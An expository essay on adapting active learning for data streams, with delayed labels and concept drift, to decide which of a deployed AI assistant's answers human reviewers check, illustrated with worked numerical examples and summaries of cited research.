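# Active learning under delayed labels and concept drift as a guide to which AI outputs people should review

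## The review problem and its terms

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples that people should label, because examples are plentiful and labels are expensive. Researchers have adapted it to data streams, where examples keep arriving, their source changes over time and labels come back late. Much of that work dates from 2011 to 2022. Organisations that run AI systems now face a problem that looks much the same. Their systems produce far more answers than staff can read, so somebody has to decide which ones a person will check.

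### An assistant with 10,000 answers a day

Suppose a company runs an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day, and users see each answer at once. Its reviewers can check 200 answers a day, and each verdict (right or wrong) comes back five days after the company picks the answer for review. Each day 2% of the answers, or 200, are wrong, but nobody knows which 200 to review.

An automatic score marks 500 of the day's answers as likely to be wrong. Of these flagged outputs, 100 are wrong, and the other 100 wrong answers are among the 9,500 unflagged ones. A flagged answer therefore has a 20% chance of being wrong and an unflagged answer about a 1% chance, so the score is very informative but still misses half the errors. Reviewers also can't read every flagged output, because 200 reviews cover only two-fifths of them.

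Verdicts also arrive late. The company requests 200 a day and each takes five days to arrive, so 1,000 are pending at any time. While the company waits for one day's verdicts, the assistant serves 50,000 answers, about 1,000 of them wrong. If the company rewrites the assistant's instructions on day 10, every verdict that arrives from day 10 to day 14 concerns an answer given under the old instructions. The first verdicts on answers given under the new instructions arrive on day 15.

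The numbers are made up, but the situation is common. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that assistants built on large language models (LLMs) often produce more answers than people can review before users see them, and that any answer below the review cutoff reaches users unreviewed. The US standards agency NIST heard similar complaints at three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff of federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which reports on those workshops and the related literature, lists the difficulty of scaling human review alongside fast rollouts. It also cites research which found that correct labels after deployment are often late, costly or missing.

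### The vocabulary of streams

The stream literature has a name for nearly every part of this example.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One thing that arrives in the stream and could receive a label | One answer, together with the question behind it |
| Label | The answer a person gives about an item | The reviewer's verdict |
| Labeller, or oracle | Whoever supplies the label | The reviewer |
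| Review budget | The number or share of items that people can inspect in a given period | 200 a day, or 2% |
| Label delay, or verification latency | The time between selecting an item and receiving its label | Five days |
| Pending label | A label that someone has requested and that has not arrived | 1,000 at any time |
| Query strategy | The rule that decides which items to send for labelling | Whatever rule picks the 200 |

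*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) formalizes the pending labels as a queue. At time t, the queue holds every item that has arrived by t and whose label is due after t, along with the prediction the model made when the item arrived. When the label is due, the item leaves the queue and the model trains on it. In this set-up, every item eventually gets its label.

In review of AI outputs, by contrast, most outputs never get a verdict. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) covers this case by giving each item i an observation time oᵢ, which may be infinite. The evidence available at time t is the set of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with i ≤ t and oᵢ ≤ t, where xᵢ is the input and yᵢ is its label. In the example, 200 of each day's answers have an observation time five days later, and the other 9,800 have an infinite one.

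A fixed delay of five days is also a simplification. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) treats the delay as uncertain and gives the example of card fraud, where confirming a disputed payment takes weeks. It adds that decisions can hide labels permanently, because a lender learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted. The paper cites a 2022 survey by Gomes and colleagues that sorts streams by whether labels are immediate or delayed, and whether all items or only some are labelled. The survey found that delayed and partial labelling, which is the company's situation, was the least explored of the four combinations.

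### Choosing what to label

*Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) describes active learning as selecting a subset of the data to label, so as to improve a model's performance when a budget limits the number of labels. In the most studied version, the learner has a closed pool of unlabelled items and can compare them all. In a stream, items arrive over time, so the learner must either decide on each one as it arrives or gather a batch and select the best few. The company in the example could use batches, waiting until evening to compare all 10,000 answers before choosing 200 to review.

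The best-known query strategy is uncertainty sampling, which picks the items for which the model's predictions are least certain. Cacciarelli and Kulahci warn that strategies built for a stream with a stable source may do poorly when the source changes, because the change can alter the scale on which the learner measures how informative an item is, or make the whole model obsolete.

### Input drift and real drift

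Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define concept drift as a change over time in the joint distribution of items and labels, P(X, y). That distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

P(X) describes which items arrive, and P(y | X) describes which label a given kind of item should get. Input drift is a change in P(X) while P(y | X) stays the same. Real drift is a change in P(y | X), so the same kind of item should now get a different label. Lu and colleagues note that the two often occur together in practice. Usage varies, and Prati and de Faria use "concept drift" only for a change in P(y | X). They call a change in P(y), the overall share of each label, "prior shift".

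Suppose that 1,000 of the assistant's 10,000 daily questions concern tax, and that it gets 11% of those and 1% of the rest wrong. That makes 110 + 90 = 200 wrong answers a day. When the filing season begins, tax questions double to 2,000 and the rest fall to 8,000. This input drift raises the number of wrong answers to 220 + 80 = 300 and the overall error rate from 2% to 3%, even though the assistant's error rate on each kind of question hasn't changed.

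Suppose instead that the mix of questions stays the same and the legislature changes a deduction, so an answer that was right in December is wrong in January. If the error rate on tax questions rises to 21% as a result, the company again has 300 wrong answers a day (210 + 90), this time through real drift. The overall error rate is the same in both cases. When the filing season begins, last month's verdicts on tax answers are still correct, though there are too few of them, but the change in the law makes some of them wrong.

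### Where drift comes from in a deployed system

At least four things can change after an AI system is deployed: its users, the model version, the prompts and tools around the model, and the standard that reviewers apply.

Input drift can occur when users change what they ask for. Anthropic (2026) found that use of its chat service Claude.ai was more varied in February 2026 than in November 2025, with the ten most common tasks making up a smaller share. New models were also released during this period, so more than one source of drift can be present at the same time.

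Deployers often can't control when a model's version changes. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) uses the term version drift for cases where a provider updates or retunes a model and previously stable workflows change their format, reasoning style or pattern of tool calls. To catch such changes, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers write down which kinds of breakage they can't accept, run a fixed set of test items several times on each new version, and hold back any version that crosses a threshold. Whether a new version counts as input drift or real drift depends on how the item is defined. If the item is the question and answer together, a new model mostly changes which items arrive, which is input drift. But if an automatic score is based only on a confidence number, the same number may now go with a different chance of error, which is real drift for that score.

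Changes to prompts and tools can change the outputs even when the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API through which developers use its models directly. Anthropic had lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, a caching bug had deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an idle hour, and a new line in the standing instructions had limited final replies to 100 words on most tasks. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after release. The company in the running example waits five days for labels, so if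 it had withdrawn such a line after four days, it would not yet have received a verdict on any affected answer.

The reviewers' standard is the most easily overlooked source of drift. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports "criteria drift" among developers who graded LLM outputs. Reading the outputs led them to revise their criteria, and the paper suggests that a change of model may call for grading again. Criteria drift is a pure case of real drift, because the same answer gets a different verdict.

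It is less clear how far experienced judges drift. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart, without telling them they would see it again. Agreement between a person's two ratings was only moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement). The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence that individual judgements vary than that standards shift in one direction. The quality of a research idea is also more a matter of taste than the correctness of a tax answer.

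Few organisations seem to monitor real drift. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that drift in input features was among the most often monitored properties. Concept drift, which the review lists separately from changes in the inputs, came last, with two sources. A likely reason is that organisations can compare inputs from week to week without labels, but need labels to detect a change in what counts as a right answer.

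### Who learns from the verdict

In stream learning, the classifier that selects items for labeling is also trained on the labels, so each label it receives can affect which items it selects next. In AI review, the model that produces the answers, the score used to select some of them and the person who judges them may all be separate.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM answers financial questions, a probe (a detector that works from the LLM's internal states) scores the answers, and human reviewers check the lowest-scoring 10–30%. A reviewer's verdict could be used to retrain the probe or the LLM, or only to correct that one answer. If nobody retrains the probe, it will keep sending the same kinds of answer to review, however many verdicts they have received, whereas a stream classifier would have learned from those verdicts, become more confident about such answers,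 and requested labels for other kinds. Park and colleagues distinguish active learning, which uses scarce labels to improve a model, from review allocation, which decides which exposed answers people should inspect.

### The case for borrowing

Practitioners have begun to use active learning to choose which AI outputs people review. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend it for choosing which records of an AI application's work a person should read, with some random records in every batch. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes using uncertainty sampling to check an LLM's decisions about clinical-trial documents. Human experts reviewed the 40 decisions in which the LLM had the least confidence and 24 others drawn at random, and they disagreed with 5 of the 40 and none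 of the 24. The difference suggests that experts disagree more often with low-confidence decisions, but with so few cases, chance alone would put all five disagreements in the low-confidence group about one time in twelve.

The argument for borrowing stream methods is roughly that they make good use of a few late labels from a changing source, and human review of AI outputs has to rely on the same kind of labels, so the methods should work there too. This conclusion follows only if five premises hold.

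1. A verdict serves the same purpose as a training label. The outputs whose labels would teach a model most are then also the ones that the company has most reason to check, whether it wants to train a model, catch errors or measure how many there are.
2. Uncertainty shows which outputs deserve review. An answer on which the model or the score is unsure is a better use of one of the 200 daily reviews than an answer on which it is sure.
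3. The reviewer's verdict is correct. When a reviewer calls an answer right or wrong, the company can treat that as the truth about the answer.
4. Late verdicts can be corrected to describe the present. From verdicts on answers that are five days old, together with what the company can see of today's answers, it can work out how the assistant is doing now.
5. Selecting outputs does not change the stream. Tomorrow's users will ask, and the assistant will answer, just as they would have if the company had picked a different 200 answers today.

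## How active learning picks items from a stream within a budget

The classic stream strategies assume that a label arrives as soon as it is requested. A five-day delay breaks that assumption, but the strategies are easier to understand if we ignore the delay. Most of them combine a measure of the model's uncertainty about an item with a rule for using the budget.

### Three measures of uncertainty

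Suppose a classifier predicts whether reviewers will call an answer right, incomplete or wrong, and gives these probabilities for two answers:

| | Right | Incomplete | Wrong | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |
| Answer B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.54 bits |

Least-confidence sampling picks the item whose most likely label has the lowest probability, which is B. Margin sampling picks the item with the smallest gap between its two most likely labels, which is A, because the classifier can hardly separate "right" from "incomplete". Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely the probability spreads over all the labels, and sampling by entropy also picks B. Cacciarelli and Kulahci call margin sampling the most widely used of the uncertainty strategies for classifiers. They also describe a different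 approach, query by committee, which trains several models and picks items on which the models disagree.

With only two labels, the three measures rank items in the same order. The least certain item is the one closest to the decision boundary, the 50:50 point where the classifier's prediction flips.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

A learner that can compare a whole day's answers takes the 200 least certain. If it must decide on each answer as it arrives, it needs a threshold, such as querying every answer with a confidence (top probability) below 0.90. If 30% of answers fall below that, the 200 reviews run out after about 667 answers, and the other 9,333 answers that day cannot be reviewed. Later, the classifier's confidence may rise until no answer falls below 0.90. The learner then stops querying, even if the source changes.

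Setting the threshold from the budget doesn't solve this. The Python library scikit-activeml (*Source code for skactiveml.stream.budgetmanager._estimated_budget_zliobaite*) sets the fixed threshold at 1/L + B(1 − 1/L), where L is the number of possible labels and B is the budget as a share of items. With two labels and a 2% budget, the threshold is 0.51, which would query exactly 2% of items if confidences were spread evenly between 0.50 and 1. But a classifier whose confidence is never below 0.89 would never trigger a query.

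### Thresholds that move

Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues developed moving thresholds in *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* (2011) and *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (2014). Their strategies first need to know how much of the budget the learner has spent recently. The learner keeps a running estimate:

û_t = û_(t−1) × (w − 1)/w + q_t

Here q_t is 1 if the learner queried item t and 0 if it didn't, and w is roughly the number of recent items that the estimate û covers. The learner may query only while û/w is below the budget B. Older queries count for less over time, so the learner only has to store one number instead of its last w decisions.

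With a 2% budget and w = 1,000, an estimate of 19.9 means the learner has queried about 1.99% of recent answers. This is under the budget, so the learner may query. If it does, the estimate becomes 19.9 × 0.999 + 1 = 20.88, or 2.09%. The estimate then shrinks by 0.1% with each answer. After 44 more answers it is below 20, and the learner can query again.

The learner uses a variable threshold, θ, to choose which answers to query. If an answer's confidence is below θ, the learner queries it and multiplies θ by 1 − s, where s is a small step. If the confidence is higher, the learner skips the answer and multiplies θ by 1 + s. θ does not change while the budget is used up.

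If θ starts at 0.90 and s = 0.01, an answer with confidence 0.85 gets a query, and θ falls to 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. The next answer has confidence 0.895, which is below the original threshold but above the new one, so it gets no query and θ rises to 0.891 × 1.01 = 0.89991. A third answer with confidence 0.895 would then get a query, provided there is budget left.

This rule is less selective at small budgets than it looks. The 1% falls and rises in the threshold cancel out only when the learner queries about half of the answers that arrive while it has budget, so the threshold drifts towards the median confidence. With a 2% budget, the learner mostly waits for its spending estimate to fall and then queries one of the first answers with below-median confidence, rather than querying the least certain 2%.

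The randomised threshold multiplies θ by a new random number for each item, so that even confident items have some chance of a query. The number comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation δ. With θ = 0.90 and scikit-activeml's default of δ = 1, an answer with confidence 0.60 has a 63% chance of a query while budget remains, and an answer with confidence 0.99 has a 46% chance, which is close to choosing at random. With δ = 0.1, the first chance rises to over 99% and the second falls to 16%.

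The split strategy separates random queries from those based on uncertainty. With probability v, 0.1 by default, an item goes to a random branch, where the learner queries it with probability B regardless of how confident it is in its prediction. Otherwise, the learner uses the variable threshold to decide whether to query the item.

The random share of queries can be much smaller than v. With a 2% budget, an answer that arrives while budget remains has a 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% chance of being queried at random. Once the threshold has settled, the same answer has about a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% chance of being queried for uncertainty. Both kinds of query draw on the same budget, so only about one of the company's 200 daily reviews would be random. If the company wants 20 random reviews a day, it should set them aside first.

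### Change far from the decision boundary

Random queries matter because uncertainty sampling can miss changes in the data, a weakness Žliobaitė and colleagues identified. The most uncertain items lie near the decision boundary, so if the change happens somewhere else, the learner gets no labels there and doesn't adapt.

In the running example, 11% of the 1,000 tax answers and 1% of the other 9,000 are wrong. A well-calibrated classifier is therefore 89% confident that a tax answer is right and 99% confident about any other answer, so uncertainty sampling uses all 200 reviews on tax answers. Suppose the company changes its refund policy, and 900 refund answers a day become wrong. The classifier is still 99% confident in them, so none goes to a reviewer. Reviewers still find about 22 errors in the 200 tax answers, and the refund errors can go unnoticed indefinitely because no tax review reveals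 them.

Suppose instead that the company uses 20 of the 200 reviews on answers picked at random from all 10,000. Each has a 9% chance of catching a wrong refund answer, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or 85%, on the first day and 98% by the end of the second. The company would miss about two tax errors a day that those 20 reviews would otherwise have found. A single error among the random reviews is weak evidence of drift, because 20 random reviews would find at least one error on about a third of ordinary days.

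Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, split the labelling budget in two for models that predict a number. One part goes to regions near items the model predicted badly. The chance of searching near an item is proportional to its squared error, so an error of 3 makes a search nine times as likely as an error of 1. For the other part, they divide the input space into cells and favour those that have gone longest without a label. Rare kinds of item then get sampled as much as common ones, whereas random draws would mostly pick common ones.

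In simulations and a case study of UK electricity prices, the method detected local drift more accurately and with fewer labels than competing methods. It would be harder to apply to an assistant's answers, because free text doesn't divide into cells as easily as a few numerical inputs do.

### Crowded regions and earlier labels

Uncertainty also doesn't measure how many future items a label would help with. *High density-focused uncertainty sampling for active learning over evolving stream data* (Ienco, Pfahringer and Žliobaitė, 2014) gives the example of a news stream with many items about politics in Ukraine and very few about research in Antarctica. The learner may be less certain about the Antarctic items, but labeling one improves few later predictions.

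Their method keeps a window of recent items and counts how many of them are closer to the new item than to any other item seen so far. If the count is zero, the learner doesn't query, however uncertain it is. Otherwise it decides by comparing the margin with a randomised threshold. The first item of a new kind therefore usually gets no query, and the second can get one only if the first is still in the window.

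Ienco and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets with budgets of 3% to 30%. It beat random sampling and the randomised threshold on flight delays and network intrusions, and performed about as well as both on electricity prices and forest types. They then reordered the forest data. When they sorted it by elevation, which creates gradual drift, the method had only a slight advantage, at budgets around 10%. When they shuffled it, which removes drift, the method did best at every budget except 5%, where it tied with the randomised threshold. Density weighting thus helped most when there was no drift. Ienco and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring records resembling each other in the unshuffled data, so drift may not be the whole explanation.

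They also found that margin worked better than confidence on almost all the datasets. Three of the four datasets have only two labels, so the two measures rank their items identically. On those three, the gain must come from how each measure's scale interacts with the moving threshold.

Plain uncertainty also doesn't reflect how many labels are behind an estimate. An answer's estimated chance of being right is 50% whether reviewers have called one of two similar answers right or five of ten, but a third verdict would teach the learner more than an eleventh. Krempl, Kottke and Spiliopoulou (2014) account for this in *Probabilistic Active Learning* by estimating how much one more label would improve accuracy.

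For each candidate, they use the number n of labels already obtained nearby and the share p̂ of those labels that are positive. The true share p is unknown, so they describe it with a Beta distribution:

p ~ Beta(n·p̂ + 1, n(1 − p̂) + 1)

The calculation has three steps.

1. For each possible value of p and each possible next label, work out how much the label would change the accuracy of predictions in that neighbourhood.
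2. Average these changes, weighting each by its probability.
3. Multiply the average by the density of items in the neighbourhood.

A neighbourhood with one positive label out of two has an expected gain of 0.10 before density weighting, while one with five out of ten has 0.038. If the second neighbourhood holds three times as many items, its weighted gain is higher, at 0.115 compared with 0.10 for the first.

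Krempl and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with fixed pools, requesting 40 labels in each run. It classified as well as or better than uncertainty sampling and a much slower method that directly minimises expected error. These tests involved no drift, and under drift the method has the same weakness as uncertainty sampling. It considers the effect of only one more label, so its expected gain is zero wherever a single label couldn't change the prediction. After the policy changed, it would request no labels in a region with hundreds of old "right" verdicts, such as the refund answers, unless the learner discounted old labels.

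### Deciding when to spend

Those calculations give each item a utility, the estimated benefit of obtaining its label. In a stream, the learner also has to decide whether to use a query now or save it for a better item. *Probabilistic Active Learning in Datastreams* (Kottke, Krempl and Spiliopoulou, 2015) does this with a balanced incremental quantile filter. The filter keeps the utilities of the last w items and sets the threshold so that the top share b of them would pass, where b is the budget. With a 2% budget and a window of 100, a new item has to rank among roughly the best two of the last 100. This threshold is based directly on the budgeted share, whereas the variable threshold drifts towards the median.

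The balancing part keeps total spending close to the plan:

θ_bal = θ − (u_max − u_min)/w_tol × (b·i − c)

Here i is the number of items seen so far, c is the number of labels obtained, u_max and u_min are the highest and lowest utilities in the window, and w_tol controls how much deviation from the budget the filter tolerates. (The published pseudocode has b(i − c) as the last factor, but only b·i − c equals zero when spending is exactly on budget.)

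Suppose utilities range from 0 to 0.5, w_tol is 50 and the quantile threshold is 0.30. After 1,000 answers, a 2% budget allows 20 queries. If the learner has made only 15, the threshold falls by 0.5/50 × 5 = 0.05, to 0.25. If it has made 25, the threshold rises to 0.35.

A filter like this is useful when reviewers must see an answer within minutes, for instance so that the company has a chance to correct it before the user acts on it. A company that can wait until evening to choose its 200 answers doesn't need one.

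### Comparisons with random sampling

Random sampling is surprisingly hard to beat when the source changes. *Empirical Comparison of Active Learning Strategies for Handling Temporal Drift* (Kumar, Shah and colleagues, 2015) compared it with several active learning strategies in 144 settings. New items arrived in batches, and the learner chose 10 or 100 from the latest batch, much as the company might each evening. The best active strategy was significantly better than random sampling in about half the settings and significantly worse in only one. This somewhat overstates the advantage of active learning, because someone choosing a strategy in advance wouldn't know which would turn out best.

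The benefit of active learning depended on the type of drift. In one set of tests, the topics that counted as relevant changed from one period to the next, which is real drift, and the benefit shrank as these changes became more frequent. In the other set, new subtypes of the target class appeared and old ones vanished, which is closer to input drift. Active learning remained useful there even when the subtypes changed often, though on the network intrusion data the benefit was mostly limited to accuracy on the top-ranked 1% of cases. Uncertainty sampling did best overall, and density sampling performed poorly when subtypes changed.

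Kumar and colleagues also found that 100 random labels almost always gave better results than 10 actively chosen ones. This may be the study's most useful finding for a company deciding whether to build a complicated selection system or hire more reviewers, although few could afford ten times as many reviews.

More recent evidence is also mixed. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that active strategies can match or underperform random selection when the learner starts with few labels, picks large batches or faces a shift in the data. It cites a comparison of seven strategies for labelling environmental sound recordings, in which only margin sampling never beat random selection. Ienco and colleagues, however, had good results with margins, and these conflicting findings suggest that no single measure works best everywhere.

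Many of these tests also use budgets larger than the company's 2%. *SiameseDuo++* (2025), which trains neural networks on labelled examples and artificial variations of them, is an exception. It tested budgets of 25%, 10% and 1% on a synthetic stream with one abrupt change, and its performance depended less on the budget than that of competing methods. According to the paper, frequent drift may call for a larger budget, and some other methods raise the budget temporarily after they detect a change.

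### Labels with different prices

All of these strategies count labels as if each cost the same, but a reviewer might check a one-line answer in a minute and need an hour for a long legal summary. Huang and Pinson (2026), in *QueryMarket*, let the price vary from item to item. Their learner buys a label only if the item passes three tests:

- its uncertainty is in the top 15% or so of recent items;
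- its expected information gain, converted into money, is at least the seller's asking price;
- the learner has enough money left in a budget that refills at every step.

For review, the price could be the minutes that a reviewer needs.

The learner also forgets old labels gradually by multiplying the weight of its past information by a factor λ at each step. If λ is 0.995 and no new labels arrive for some kind of item, the learner's uncertainty about that kind doubles in about 139 steps and keeps growing until another query is worthwhile. The learner therefore queries neglected regions occasionally, which helps it notice changes far from the boundary without random queries. But this uncertainty depends only on the inputs and the time since similar items were labeled, so a sudden change in what counts as the right answer doesn't speed up the next query.

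Huang and Pinson tested the method on solar power forecasts for one site, with simulated prices. When the learner paid the seller's asking price, it bought 458 labels for £46.41 and had a lower final error than random buying, which obtained 456 for £46.73. Because the numbers and costs were almost equal, the lower error probably came from choosing better items. When the learner paid its own bid instead, it bought only 47 labels for £45.33, while random buying obtained 802 for £46.16, and the learner still had the lowest final error.

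On synthetic data with the same bid-based pricing, however, the result reversed, and a greedy rule that bought every label it could afford predicted best. It bought 17,000 labels for about £10, while the selective method spent £102 on 79. The greedy rule won because its bids, and so its prices, were tiny. Careful selection therefore helps most when each label is expensive, as it is when a person has to read the answer.

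## What late labels do to the choice of items

The strategies described so far update after every label, so each choice takes account of the ones before it. When labels arrive late, the learner makes many choices before it sees the result of the first. Gomes and colleagues warn in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) that tests that ignore this delay can make active learning look better than it is, especially when human experts supply the labels, because the model seems to improve sooner than it could in practice.

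### Kinds of delay

Cacciarelli and Kulahci distinguish between null delay, where the label arrives at once, intermediate delay, where it arrives later, and extreme delay, where it never arrives. Under extreme delay, the learner is close to working without labels. The company's reviewed answers have an intermediate delay, and its unreviewed answers have an extreme one.

An intermediate delay can be constant or random. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) also allows for random delays whose distribution changes over time, as it would if half the reviewers went on holiday.

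A delay affects the choice of items more when its length depends on the item. If every verdict takes five days because reviewers work through a queue in order, the verdicts that have arrived are out of date but otherwise represent what the company requested. Similarly, Prati and de Faria note that a delay unrelated to the model or the label only makes a performance estimate lag. But if difficult answers take longer to check, the verdicts that arrive first are mostly about easy ones.

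### Easy cases come back first

Suppose the company's 200 daily reviews all go to flagged answers, so 40 of them are wrong. Reviewers return 150 straightforward answers after two days, and 20 of those are wrong. The other 50 need a specialist and come back after 14 days, and 20 of those are wrong. The average delay is still five days, and there are still 1,000 pending labels. But two days after selection, only 13% of the verdicts returned so far on that day's answers are "wrong", while the true share is 20%. Of the 1,000 pending labels, 700 are for hard cases that are with specialists.

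If nothing changes for a few weeks, each day's incoming verdicts have the right mix, because 50 slow verdicts on answers from two weeks ago arrive with 150 quick ones. The distortion comes back after every change. If the company rewrites the assistant's instructions on day 10, every verdict on the new answers from day 12 to day 23 is on a straightforward one. A classifier that can't distinguish straightforward answers from hard ones will then underestimate the risk of both. If it can, it still has no new labels for the hard answers and may keep requesting labels for more of them.

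Advertising data show this pattern. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, predicted whether people who click on an advert will later do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something. That can take days or weeks, and until it happens, a future buyer looks the same as someone who will never buy. They sorted the eventual buyers in their test data into five equal groups by delay. Even a model trained on the true final labels did worse on the slower groups, so slower cases tended to be harder to predict. By the time of training, the quickest group made up 25.8% of the purchases already observed but 21.4% of all eventual purchases. Compared with the model trained on final labels, a model trained on the observed labels did better on the quick group and worse on the slow groups.

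Label delay is probably more closely linked to an item's difficulty in review than in advertising, because harder items take reviewers longer, while the delay in advertising depends on the customer.

Delay can also depend on the label. Prati and de Faria simulated a stream in which frauds took 60 steps to confirm and legitimate payments took 5. Recall, the share of frauds that the model caught, was 0.859 on the labels that had arrived and 0.711 on all labels. The surplus of legitimate payments among the early labels can't explain this gap, as they suggest, because recall counts only frauds. The simulated model catches 81% of frauds in the long run, so both figures probably reflect chance in a single run. In a similar simulation that they repeated 200 times, the average error in recall was only 0.003. The delay does distort how common fraud appears to be. With the weights they gave to older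 labels, frauds would make up about 8% of the confirmed evidence, compared with 20% of the stream.

### Hurrying slow labels or choosing quick ones

The wait for a label carries information of its own. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, gives the example of a user who hasn't bought anything by day 7 and is therefore less likely to buy at all. In the simplest case, where every item has the same chance q of getting its label by a deadline, Gaikwad measures what the learner knows at that deadline, as a share of what it would know with every label, by

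η = q + (1 − q) × (H − H_late)/H

Here H is the entropy of an item's label, and H_late is its entropy once the learner knows that the label is late. If lateness gives no information about the label, η equals q.

In the example, 75% of verdicts are back after five days. A flagged answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, an entropy of 0.72 bits. If its verdict is still missing after five days, the chance is 40% and the entropy is 0.97 bits. So η = 0.75 + 0.25 × (0.72 − 0.97)/0.72 = 0.66. The company has only about two-thirds of the information, even with three-quarters of the verdicts, because the missing verdicts are the hardest to guess.

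Gaikwad also considers a learner that can pay to speed up a few labels. The proposed rule scores each item by multiplying how much the plausible classifiers disagree about it by the probability that its label will miss the deadline, then speeds up labels for the highest-scoring items. In the example, the rule would speed up reviews only for specialist cases. Gaikwad proves that the rule achieves at least 63% of the best possible result on its own measure of progress, but does not prove that it makes the final classifier more accurate.

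The opposite approach is to favour items that people can label quickly. Parreira and Prati tested this on electricity prices in *Active Learning in Data Stream with Intermediate Latency* (2019). Their one labeller handled one item at a time and took twice as long over price falls as over price rises. With delays of 600 items for rises and 1,200 for falls, a strategy that weighed uncertainty against the expected wait reached 61% accuracy, compared with 58% for random selection and 51% for plain uncertainty sampling. With delays of 50 and 100 items, it did slightly worse than both.

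Preferring quick labels can leave the slow class unexplored. Adding random picks to counter this raised accuracy in four of the eight settings. The results are noisy, because at the longest delays the labeller could finish only 15 to 30 items in the whole stream. Each slow item in this set-up also blocked all other labelling, whereas in a company with many reviewers, a specialist can spend two weeks on one answer while colleagues check others.

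### Two mistakes of a delay-blind strategy

A delay-blind strategy makes two mistakes because it judges an item by the labels available now, although the new label will be useful only later.

The first mistake is to count old labels that will have expired by the time a new one arrives. Many stream learners cope with drift by training only on a sliding window of recent items. Suppose the company's classifier uses answers from the last eight days. On day 20, it has verdicts on answers from days 12 to 15, including plenty about tax, so the strategy requests no more tax labels. A label requested that day would arrive on day 25. By then the window starts at day 17, so all of those tax verdicts have dropped out.

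The second mistake is to request more labels for a kind of item while earlier ones are still pending. Suppose the company launches a voucher scheme, and users ask 300 nearly identical questions about it every day. The classifier has no labels for voucher answers and gives each a 50% chance of being right, so uncertainty sampling assigns all 200 daily reviews to them. It does the same on each of the next four days, because no verdicts have come back. By the time the first verdicts arrive on day 6, the company has requested 1,000 reviews of voucher answers and none of anything else. If the answers are all right or all wrong for the same reason, the classifier would have learned nearly as much from the first 20 verdicts.

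*Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) describes this effect as oversampling the regions where labels seem most useful. Bursts of similar items, which are common, make it worse. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) cites evidence that images of the same category tend to arrive together. It also reports that accuracy always fell further as the delay grew, gradually on some datasets and suddenly on others, so it is hard to predict how much accuracy a delay will take away.

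### Forgetting and simulating

Pham and colleagues (2022) correct both mistakes by estimating an item's utility at the time its label will arrive. If the window covers w items and the delay is d, the learner at item t trains on items from t − w up to t. When the label arrives, the window will run from t + d − w up to t + d. With a window of 500 and a delay of 200, the calculation at item 1,000 looks like this:

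| Items already chosen for labelling | Label at item 1,000 | Label at item 1,200 | Delay-blind strategy | Pham and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500–699 | Known | Expired | Counts it | Forgets it |
| 700–799 | Known | Known | Counts it | Counts it |
| 800–999 | Pending | Known | Ignores it | Simulates it |

Both methods use labels from a span of 300 items, but they share only 100 of those items.

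To simulate a pending label, the method first estimates the probability of each possible answer from the labels nearby:

p(y | x) = (nearby labels equal to y + 1) / (all nearby labels + C)

C is the number of possible labels, and nearby labels get more weight when their items are more similar. With two possible labels and no labeled items nearby, each possible label has a probability of 50%. With three "right" labels on practically identical answers, the probability of "right" is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%.

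The method can then fill in the pending label in two ways. With bagging, it draws a label at random according to these probabilities and calculates the new item's utility as if that label were correct. It repeats this several times (three in the tests) and averages the results. With fuzzy labelling, it adds the pending item to the training data once for each possible label, here as "right" with a weight of 0.8 and as "wrong" with a weight of 0.2, and calculates the utility once.

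The choice of method matters for the voucher answers. Suppose ten of them are pending. Fuzzy labelling adds the equivalent of five "right" and five "wrong" verdicts, so the classifier still gives the next voucher answer a 50% chance, and uncertainty sampling still picks it. Probabilistic active learning also considers how many labels are behind an estimate. Before density weighting, its expected gain from one more label falls from 0.167 with no labels nearby to 0.038 with five of each. Bagging lowers the average gain further, to about 0.01. Only about a quarter of random draws split exactly five to five, and in all the others the gain is zero because a single extra label couldn't change the prediction.

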